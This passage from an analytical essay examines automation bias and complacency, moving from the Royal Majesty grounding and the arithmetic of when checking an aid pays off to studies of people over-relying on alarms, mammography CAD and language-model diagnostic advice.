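He also testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 he had compared the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, an independent system that uses radio stations on land, and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because less than an hour later the ship was approaching a buoy about 15 miles from the one he was expecting. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C was faulty, so the two positions should have differed by roughly that distance. He may have misread the display, misremembered the comparison or never made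 it.

In a rare first-hand account of explaining away, the second officer told investigators that he had reported the missing buoy as seen because the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". He admitted that he had seen the buoys both by eye and on radar on earlier voyages. It is unclear from the record of his response whether he found similar explanations for the red lights and the discoloured water or gave them no thought.

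Radar does sometimes miss a buoy, so his explanation could have been right. The mistake is to explain away each sign separately and return to the original level of confidence each time. Suppose he started out 99% sure of the ship's position, and the red lights, the missing buoy and the white water were each ten times as likely if the ship was off course. If the signs were independent, his confidence should have fallen to 91% after the first, 50% after the second and 9% after the third. An officer who explains away each sign and starts again at 99% never falls below 91%. The factor of ten is invented, and it is probably too low for the red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes generally cannot see.

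The accident also reveals a weakness in Mosier's remedy. She writes that if the displays in an electronic cockpit are coherent, the pilot should be able to trust them. On the *Royal Majesty*, the map, the hourly positions on the chart and the GPS agreed because they all depended on the same receiver. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own calculation. But once the GPS was using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same speed and heading, so they stayed almost identical while the ship drifted. Agreement between displays is evidence only to the extent that they can be wrong independently, as Loran-C and the view from the bridge could be.

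The officers had also learned to expect a warning of GPS trouble, because earlier trouble had made the map jump and set off the alarm. On this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent, so they probably assumed the GPS was working.

### Judging the officers afterwards

The table makes the grounding look easier to avoid than it was. It leaves out everything on the bridge that seemed normal, and it pairs each sign with an explanation that nobody on board had at the time. Investigators also do not study voyages on which a buoy fails to appear but the ship is where it should be. Without those cases, we cannot tell how alarming a missing buoy should have been.

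*Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people often blame a failure on erratic individuals in a system that otherwise worked as designed. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation among the causes, but it also listed poor training by the cruise line and faults in the design of the bridge. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) contrasts two approaches to such cases. One judges an individual's thinking against a norm, and the other looks at how people and equipment together make sense of a situation. The second seems more useful for explaining why a receiver could mark its data as invalid without anyone on the bridge finding out.

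To allow for hindsight, the officers are best judged by standards they knew before the accident, but some of their decisions still fell short. The master's standing orders required officers to report a buoy that failed to appear, but the second officer reported seeing one he had not seen. That was wrong whether or not the ship was off course, and it deprived the master of a clue that it was. The chief officer's failure to confirm the first buoy was also poor practice, though the coincidence makes it more understandable.

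The accident does little to test theories of automation bias. The NTSB cited Mosier and Skitka's work to explain the officers' behaviour, so its conclusion is partly based on that theory and does not independently support it.

### When the aid is right and the operator is sure

The mistaken belief on the *Royal Majesty* came from the automation, but operators can also disregard a correct aid because they resist evidence against a mistaken belief of their own. Mumaw and colleagues describe several crashes, including Tatarstan Airlines Flight 363, in which pilots who had probably lost their sense of orientation pushed the nose down towards the ground. They kept pushing while the cockpit warning called out "terrain, terrain", in some cases for ten seconds or more.

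Mumaw and colleagues think these pilots were more likely to have been unaware of the warning than to have trusted their bodies over the machine, because stress and confusion had narrowed their attention. This also shows a limit of the SEEV model, in which a loud and vital warning should attract attention easily.

Experiments give a better idea of how often people fail to use correct advice, but they seldom establish how sure people were beforehand. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing study, correct alerts prevented about five out of six harmful prescriptions. Some of the medical students who still made the error may have been confident that the prescription was safe, and others may have barely read the alert.

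In their 2024 trust game, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck recorded players' beliefs before they saw the AI's advice. Among players who thought a stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 56% kept to their own judgment when an AI recommended cooperating. This result suggests excessive trust in AI, but it also shows that a firm belief prevailed more often than not. The players who resisted were not necessarily wrong, since the advice could have been mistaken.

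Rejecting an aid is sometimes the right response. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a traffic display that suddenly shows another aircraft 100 feet directly below, when nothing was nearby and air traffic control has mentioned nothing. The pilot should recognise that the display is probably showing the pilot's own aircraft. But Carroll and colleagues also cite research in which people who had seen a system fail trusted its information less and used it less, which would also affect the occasions when the information is right.

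Even when an operator is right to keep a belief, a reliable aid's disagreement should weaken it. Suppose that a doctor is 95% sure that a patient has one of two possible diseases, and a program that is right 90% of the time indicates the other. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the doctor's diagnosis fall from 19 to 1 to

19 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 2.1 to 1

which is a probability of about 68%. The doctor's diagnosis is still the better bet. But there is now almost a one-in-three chance that it is wrong, and a further test that seemed unnecessary at 95% may well be worth doing.

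## When skipping a check is reasonable and when it is an error

A further check, even a glance at a gauge, is worth making only if the time and attention it takes matter less than the mistake it might prevent. An operator who has several other jobs to do and an aid that is nearly always right could fairly argue that skipping most checks is good practice, and that it looks like an error only because an experimenter planted a failure.

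In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection precise by arguing that operators are complacent only if they look at a display less often than an optimal observer would. Missing a signal does not prove complacency, because even an optimal observer with several displays to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their remark that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

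A simple case shows what an optimal rate of looking might be. Suppose that unannounced faults arise at a rate of λ per minute, that each costs *D* for every minute it goes unnoticed, and that one look costs *c*. An operator who looks every *T* minutes spends *c*/*T* per minute on looking. The average fault goes unnoticed for half an interval, so faults cost λ*DT*/2 per minute. The total cost is lowest when

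*T* = √(2*c* / λ*D*)

If checking a display takes five seconds, a fault occurs once in 50 hours, and each minute a fault goes unnoticed adds ten minutes of repair work, the best interval between checks is about seven minutes. If faults were four times rarer, the interval would only double, to 14 minutes. On these figures, an operator who doesn't check for an hour is complacent, but one who misses a fault for six minutes may have done nothing wrong.

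In real work, nobody knows these quantities well. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, says the optimum is very difficult to define rigorously. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to define it for a simulated flight with several tasks, one of them automated. Applying their model to earlier results, they found that people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

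In their model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas in the formula above, rarer faults justify less frequent checks. The best strategy therefore depends on how the modeller assigns penalties, and so does any judgement that an operator is complacent.

### What the word "complacency" explains

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make a more basic criticism in *Human factors and folk models*. They call complacency a folk model, an everyday explanation that researchers have adopted without making it measurable. In their view, such models replace one label with another, cannot be proved wrong, and spread to situations they were never meant to cover. Saying that an operator missed a signal because of complacency is circular if the missed signal is the only evidence of complacency. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker makes the same criticism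 of Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 account of complacency.

A railway example supports the criticism. According to Aerossurance, British investigators classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the track worker accidents and incidents they examined, which went back to 2005. In a near miss at Bessacarr in 2015, a team walked back from work after lunch while trains were still running. They had made the same walk earlier without incident and assumed it would be safe again. All of them agreed that complacency had played a part, but that assumption explains their behaviour just as well without the label.

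One reply is to define such words by how researchers measure them. De Winter (2014) proposes this for workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*. Complacency could then mean, for instance, opening too few of the readings that a diagnosis requires, and a claim that operators were complacent could be shown to be false. By this measure, the students in the first Berlin experiment were on average not very complacent, because they opened nearly all the necessary readings.

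Another reply is to supply the missing mechanism. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, based on neural networks, that reproduces both the decline in monitoring under automation and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time. This account uses "complacency" only as a name for the decline, which it explains by how the model works.

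These replies work for experiments that record what people looked at, but they do little to support accident reports that infer complacency from the accident itself. Dekker and Hollnagel seem right about those reports.

### A rule for a single message

An operator who would otherwise follow a message should check it first when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *r* the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* the loss the operator would then avoid, and *C* the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and reveals nine out of ten errors. The table gives losses in working time.

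| Aid is wrong | Loss from following a wrong message | Average saving per check | Worth 20 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 2 hours | 6.5 seconds | No |
| 1 time in 20 | 2 hours | 324 seconds | Yes |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 100 hours | 324 seconds | Yes |

An operator in the first row who handles 5,000 messages a year and checks none of them will follow about five wrong ones. Checking them all would take about 28 hours and save about nine hours. An investigator who studied only one of the five errors would find that the operator never opened the reading and that a 20-second check could have prevented the loss, and might well call the operator negligent. The third row shows why skipping the check would be indefensible with an engine fire, even if the aid were just as reliable.

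Six of the 94 directives given to Skitka's students were wrong, and a glance at an accurate gauge or map would have revealed the error. Checking was therefore worthwhile unless the burden of a glance was more than about 6% of the harm from an error. Skitka assigned no value to either, but a glance at another part of the same screen seems unlikely to have been that burdensome.

Whether skipping a check is reasonable also depends on whose losses count. If a company pays its staff by the number of cases they close, time spent checking reduces their pay, while a customer or patient bears most of the loss from a missed error. Skipping the check may then be reasonable for the employee but a mistake for everyone else.

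People who skip a check they should have made may have underestimated the risk, or they may have understood and accepted it. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper Aerossurance summarises, recommends that investigators ask which happened instead of writing "complacency". Someone who underestimates *p* needs better information about the aid, but that information will not help someone who knows *p* and cares too little about *L*.

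In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) showed 72 students a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An automated system also gave the students its own verdict. Students gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and two points were deducted if they took a second look at the picture. A second look that corrected a wrong answer was therefore worth 20 points before the deduction. If 20% of the system's verdicts were wrong, a second look could be worth up to 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, twice the deduction.

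But the students had already glanced at the picture, which changes the calculation. Suppose the glance alone was right 80% of the time and its errors were independent of the system's. When glance and system agreed, the chance that both were wrong was 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 6%, so a second look was worth at most 1.2 points, compared with up to ten points when they disagreed. The students would have done best to look again only after a disagreement, which would have happened with about a third of the pictures.

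Wiczorek and Meyer described the task to some students as cancer screening and to others as sorting tissue, with identical payments. Students looked again more often in the cancer version, mainly when their system was prone to false alarms, so they were not responding to the points alone.

The students also looked again more often after the system indicated there was no 3, even when both kinds of verdict were right 80% of the time. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students were especially reluctant to miss something. Looking again may also have been sensible, because students could be fairly sure of a 3 they had spotted, but if they hadn't spotted one, they might have overlooked it.

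### Which source to believe

Once an operator has looked and found a conflict, the cost of looking no longer matters. Suppose that a fault and no fault were equally likely beforehand, that the aid is right 90% of the time and the gauge 80%, and that their errors are independent. The aid is right and the gauge wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When they disagree, the probability that the aid is right is

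0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%

An operator who still believes the aid here is not biased, but the disagreement with the gauge has raised the chance that the aid is wrong from 10% to 31%. Consulting a third source is therefore about three times as valuable as it was before the operator looked at the gauge.

Skitka told her students that the gauge was always right. In that case, the 0.2 becomes zero, and so does the probability that the aid is right when the two disagree. Siding with the aid is then never justified, however reliable it is. The demands of the joystick might excuse students who didn't look at the gauge, but not those who read it and still followed the aid.

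Real faults are seldom as likely as not. If only one flight in 1,000 has an engine fire, and the same aid reports a fire while the gauge reads normal, the odds of a fire are

(1 / 999) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.00225

or about 0.2%. The operator should now believe the gauge, although it is the less accurate of the two.

The answer changes so much because "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, distinguish the share of real events that an alarm system announces from the share of its alarms that are true. When events are rare, a system can announce most of them even though most of its alarms are false. Operators learn from experience mainly how often the alarms are true. If 90% of the aid's fire alarms are true, that figure already accounts for how rare fires are, and the answer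 is 69% again.

### What makes people check less

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies selected from 890 papers, found that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task to do. Researchers had long thought that it occurred only when people did several tasks at once. The single tasks in which it appeared typically involved diagnosis and an aid that was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest that mental load is the common factor.

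The studies compared here had tasks that differed in many other ways, and few of them reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Experiments that varied the difficulty directly give less support. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, neither more complex cases nor interruptions affected the number of automation bias errors.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four experiments, with 256 participants, on how the time needed to check an alarm affects people's responses to it. Participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm system while working on at least one other task, and between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants left many of them unanswered, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. In the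 second, participants could check an alarm against raw data, which took time from the other task. Being able to check greatly reduced the effect.

The researchers expected people to check less if checking took more effort, but in the third experiment the benefit of being able to check did not depend on the effort. In the fourth experiment, an additional task did affect that benefit. Perhaps a slower check matters little when people have time to spare.

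The evidence that people check less when checking takes more steps is thin. The decline in the Berlin life-support experiments was small. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a finding that people rely more on an AI when checking its output takes more effort. The effect is probably real, but other demands on the operator's time may matter more than the length of the check.

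People also depart from the best policy when they cannot check at all. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which most participants followed roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. If 80% of alarms are true, and following a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, then following every alarm gives the right response 80% of the time. Following a random 80% of them gives the right response only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Operators may ration their attention sensibly in particular cases, but we cannot assume that they do so in general.

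### How people learn to stop checking

Operators seldom know how often their aid fails, so they have to learn it on the job. Whenever the aid is right, skipping a check saves time and does no harm. Each correct message therefore reinforces the habit of not checking, which can form before the aid first fails.

Many models of learning assume that people move their estimate part of the way towards the latest outcome:

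new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (outcome − old estimate)

Let the estimate be the chance that the aid is wrong, and let the outcome be 1 for a wrong message and 0 for a correct one. Suppose an operator starts with an estimate of 20%, *a* is 0.1, and checking is worthwhile when the estimate is above 5%. Each correct message multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so it falls below 5% after 14 correct messages in a row. If the aid is actually wrong one time in ten, the operator should keep checking, but there is a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) that the first 14 messages will all be correct.

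An operator who stops checking at that point may never find out whether this was a mistake, because errors that only a check would reveal now look like correct messages. The operator's estimate of how often the automation fails keeps falling until a failure causes visible damage. Operators who check too much soon learn that they are wasting time, but nothing similar corrects those who check too little.

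Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, fitted a reward-learning model to the behaviour of 60 students. The students earned three units of ore per second by keeping the mouse on a moving box. They could earn another 100 by responding when a cart turned red, which meant it was full, but they had to switch windows to see it. A tone signalled full carts, though it missed some and sometimes sounded for carts that were not full. The four versions of this alarm were equally good at telling full carts from the rest, but some sounded more readily than others. The version that sounded most readily announced 91% of full carts and gave a false alarm for 15% of the others, while the one that sounded least readily had rates of 67% and 3%.

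Students responded to about 97% of the tones whichever version they had. They also kept switching windows without a tone, about equally often in all four groups. In the model, finding a full cart rewards the choice that led to it. Waiting for the tone was rewarded more because the tone was usually right, but looking without a tone was rewarded enough to persist.

Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to how little was lost by looking. If a look took two seconds, it meant giving up six units of ore for a possible gain of 100, so it was worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a full, unannounced cart was above 6%. A learner in this situation has little reason to stop checking, but does have reason to stop when each check means a large loss and almost never finds anything.

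The model reproduced the number of prompted looks almost perfectly and the number of unprompted ones fairly well. Students who answer nearly every tone will look more often when there are more tones, so the match on prompted looks is less impressive than it sounds. The fit also does not show that people learn in this way. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) used a model that stores individual experiences in memory to match people's decisions to rely on a search aid. The model of Zuniga and colleagues does not store individual experiences.

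Direct evidence on whether checking fades is mixed. Wiczorek and Meyer's students looked again as often in the second block of 80 pictures as in the first. The Berlin students cut back only on inessential readings, but some apparently stopped taking in the essential ones they still opened. Learning from rewards could explain this lapse, because as long as the aid is right, an operator who barely looks at a reading does as well as one who studies it.

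### Aids that miss events and aids that raise false alarms

People also learn which kind of message to doubt. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and doing nothing while the aid is silent "reliance". Several earlier studies found that false alarms reduced both, although one would expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed events to reduce reliance. One proposed explanation was that people notice false alarms more than missed events, which may pass without anyone realising that the aid has failed.

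In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) studied 68 people who monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. The aid was prone either to misses or to false alarms, and the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Participants complied more with the aid that missed events and relied more on the one that gave false alarms. Their trust fell by similar amounts with both.

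A general loss of trust cannot explain this, because it would have reduced both compliance and reliance. The participants seem to have learned separately how much to trust an alarm and how much to trust the absence of one, a difference that a single rating of trust would not have shown.

The experiment makes it more likely that the earlier results were partly due to noticeability, but it does not rule out a wider effect of false alarms. False alarms could have reduced reliance somewhat and still left it higher than with an aid that missed events.

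When people can look again, false alarms may also affect how they respond when the aid gives no alarm. In Wiczorek and Meyer's cancer-screening task, students whose system gave many false alarms frequently re-checked cases whether or not it had raised an alarm. An aid with many false alarms can therefore make operators more watchful, but the extra checking uses up time the aid was supposed to save.

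## When the cue is an AI system's finding or written answer

An early program for reading mammograms (breast-screening X-rays) placed about two marks on the average woman's images, many of them false. So many false alarms can make readers more confident that an unmarked image is safe, because the program seems to mark almost anything.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested what happens when the program fails to mark a cancer. They showed 60 cases with the program's marks to 20 British film readers (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and a breast clinician). Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the program had missed 20 of them, far more than usual. The readers caught surprisingly few, so the researchers showed the same images without marks to 19 other readers. The table gives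 the share of cancers for which readers would have recalled the woman for further tests.

| What the program did | Cancers | Recalled, with the program | Recalled, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding them changes the last row to 33% against 54%. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and readers with the program recalled fewer women, by nine percentage points, even when it had marked the cancer correctly. That difference may be due to chance. If it instead means that these readers were generally less ready to recall women, the lack of marks accounts for about 16 of the 25 points in the last row.

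Relying on the absence of a mark had also been sensible until then. All 20 readers had used the program in an earlier trial, where at most a quarter of the unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set a third were, and nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial.

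### What radiologists look at

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made a similar comparison using a current AI product and an eye tracker. Ten experienced readers from the British screening programme judged 60 cases without the AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

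Their eyes also paused less often on these images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the published paper, in which the researchers attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But a 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems small beside the loss of almost half the detections. The rate also doesn't show whether readers never looked at the tumour or looked at it and dismissed it.

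On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it, so they did not simply obey it. Each mark carries a suspicion score out of 100, and one reason for the improvement may be that a low score reassures readers despite the mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case whose marks scored 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. Iversen's *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time* (2025) describes the same reaction to low scores in another eye-tracking study.

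With the AI, the readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed and also fewer of the healthy women it had marked. Part of the fall in detection may therefore be due to a general reluctance to recall, as in the 2004 comparison, rather than to the missing mark. The results for correctly marked cancers would help to separate these explanations.

Radiologists can look at less of an image and still read it more accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, the study that Iversen describes, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI. With the AI, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but spent a second longer on the cancers. Their overall accuracy improved, and they took no longer. The AI was presumably right in most cases, so narrowing the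 search helped. Taib and colleagues deliberately used a set in which the AI was wrong in almost half the cases, and narrowing the search would do the most harm in those cases.

Marks can also widen the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays. On correctly marked images, the radiologists looked at about ten percentage points more of the lungs and read for almost five seconds longer when the marks were visible than when they were hidden. Only 12 images contained a growth but no mark, and the three radiologists responded to these very differently from one another.

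| Radiologist | Median reading time with marks | Unmarked growths found without the aid | Unmarked growths found with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 seconds | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 2 | 5.2 seconds | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 3 | 13.2 seconds | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The reading times come from the correctly marked images. Only the fastest reader was harmed when the aid marked nothing, and an average over the three readers would hide this harm. One case can't show that fast readers in general are affected this way, but in a reading study with 10 or 12 participants, two or three people like this could produce much of the result.

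### Recognising the abnormality and following the AI anyway

Missing or wrong marks may also affect what people decide after they have found something. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports laboratory experiments in which participants searched for masses and judged whether they were cancerous. In one experiment, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software's cue was wrong, so the cue had influenced how they judged a mass they had already found. The same laboratory has seen this effect in only some of its experiments.

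Radiologists rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, in which each category indicates a degree of suspicion and a recommended next step. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because these figures are not compared with unaided reading, the gaps reflect both the help of good suggestions and the harm of bad ones.

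The clearest sign of discounting comes from radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, who rated breast images and then chose how to manage the patient, with an AI's risk estimate in front of them. When the estimate was wrong but the resident had put the image in the right category, the resident still changed the patient's management to fit the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents paired a wrong category with the right management in 4.3% of evaluations.

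These residents had taken in what the image showed, so neither failing to look nor looking without seeing explains their choice. Their result is therefore more likely to show the strong form of automation bias than the pathology study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, but this is not certain. A resident may have been unsure of the category, or may have treated the AI's estimate as additional evidence because the image gave only some of the relevant information about the patient. Such a resident would have given the AI too much weight, but would not have given up a settled opinion to follow it.

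An AI's label can also distort the evidence people gather afterwards. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a drug. The labels were wrong, since all the patients responded alike. Although the physicians could see the outcome of each treatment, they gave more doses to the patients labelled highly sensitive and judged the drug more effective in them. Their attitude to AI made no difference. Lead author Aranzazu Viñas told Digital Health Insights that physicians made the same mistake in a second experiment, where the drug had no effect.

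The outcomes should have shown that the label was wrong. But a physician who treats one group more often also sees more recoveries after treatment in that group, including patients who would have recovered anyway. Unless she compares them with untreated patients in the same group, the outcomes will appear to confirm the wrong label.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model such as ChatGPT gives its advice in sentences, often with reasons, and a doctor has to check that advice against a case history instead of a gauge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half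 the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

The physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with partly wrong advice in 76.1%. This average understates the harm on the flawed cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound recommendations, its accuracy on the other three was

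2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7%

which is about 29 points lower.

Every physician in this trial had access to the AI, so the result does not show that those given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The researchers inferred automation bias from the scores and did not measure whether physicians checked the advice. A physician who read the recommendation, searched a textbook and misunderstood the case would have the same score as one who copied the answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, but this figure only measures how many used the aid.

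Doctors and AI models can make the same mistake independently, so measuring the effect of AI advice requires a comparison group that doesn't see it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which an AI produced a diagnosis in every simulated consultation, but only some of the physicians could see it. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who did not see it.

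Comparison with the hidden condition suggests that the AI's advice accounts for about 16 of the 57 percentage points, and a difference of that size could be due to chance. Without that condition, the full 57% would have looked like the rate at which doctors follow bad advice. These were the AI's own errors, though, and a case that misleads an AI may well mislead a doctor too. If researchers invent the error, fewer doctors would probably make it unprompted, so the advice may account for more of the errors in the Pakistani trial.

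Doctors may still benefit from language models despite these two results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews trials that compared physicians who had a model with physicians who used conventional resources. One from 2024 found no significant improvement in diagnosis with GPT-4, while a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors did better with an AI, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs. As with Skitka's students, an aid can raise the overall score and still cause errors when it fails.

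### How often people open the sources

The best direct measurement of how people seek information after an AI answer comes from web searches. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let researchers record their browsing for a month. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary above the ordinary results.

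| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Stopped browsing | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure, for clicks on sources under a summary, is the one relevant to whether users check the answer. Users who open one of these sources already have an answer and may be testing it, although some will only want more detail. People usually click ordinary results to find an answer, so the fall in those clicks from 15% to 8% partly means that they no longer needed to look for one.

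Pew also did not assign the summaries at random. They appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words, but for only 8% of those with one or two. People who type one or two words often want to reach a particular website, and they would click through to it with or without a summary. Some of the difference in clicks therefore comes from the kind of search.

A user who reads only the summary gets the correct answer with less effort if the summary is right, but probably leaves with the error if it is wrong. Pew's data show that people rarely verify summaries. They don't show how often this misleads people, because Pew recorded neither the accuracy of the summaries nor what people believed afterwards. Under the rule that weighs the time a check takes against the loss it might prevent, not opening the source is plainly reasonable for a question about a film's release date, but would often be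 a mistake for one about the dose of a medicine. The 1% figure covers both kinds of question.

### Reading the citations and still going wrong

Opening the sources does not guarantee a more accurate belief either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and the sources it cited. Before giving a final answer, the physicians had to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was right.

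The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they disagreed with the AI, their response depended heavily on the citations. The first two rows of the table come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them by addition.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
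| AI right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 switched |
| Physician right at first, AI wrong | 8 of 23 kept their own answer | 23 of 25 kept it |
| Right in the end | 101 of 144 (70%) | 40 of 75 (53%) |
| Right if they had always taken the AI's answer | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

Chanda and colleagues highlight the second row. Physicians kept a correct answer despite a wrong one from the AI in 92% of cases when no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 35% when one did. The researchers call this a key safety risk, and in a clinic it would be serious for 15 patients to lose a correct diagnosis.

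But the bottom row shows that when a citation seemed supportive and only the physician or the AI was right, it was the AI in 84% of cases. A physician who switched to the AI's answer every time would have got more answers right than these physicians did, and by a similar margin when no citation seemed supportive. Judged by the number of right answers, they relied on this AI too little in both situations, even though their most striking errors came from relying on it too much. Switching would be less worthwhile with a less accurate AI, or where a wrong switch does more damage than a missed correction.

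The comparison also does not prove that citations persuade people. The researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and a physician already convinced by the answer may have read its sources more generously. Only 48 decisions involved a physician who was right and an AI that was wrong.

A citation is a weaker check than a gauge. The AI retrieved the sources itself and wrote its answer from them, so the two tend to agree even when it has looked in the wrong place. A cited passage may accurately describe a disease that the patient doesn't have. To catch this, the physician has to compare the source with the patient as well as with the AI's answer.

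### Confidence, explanations and agreement

A warning light looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak, and a fluent paragraph often does too. Xu, a researcher interviewed for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, argues that "the fluency of the answer can hide the uncertainty underneath it". This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it reviewed directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant wording and record what they looked up.

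Telling operators how reliable an answer is can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

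The traffic light was also an automated cue, because it averaged the verdicts of three other language models. A physician who rejected a recommendation because the light was red had swapped one shortcut for a better one and might not have examined the case more closely. The scores don't show whether physicians checked the cases or just followed the light. They also don't show whether the light or the accuracy figure affected the results, since the physicians saw both or neither.

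The effects of explanations have varied between experiments. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not undo the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

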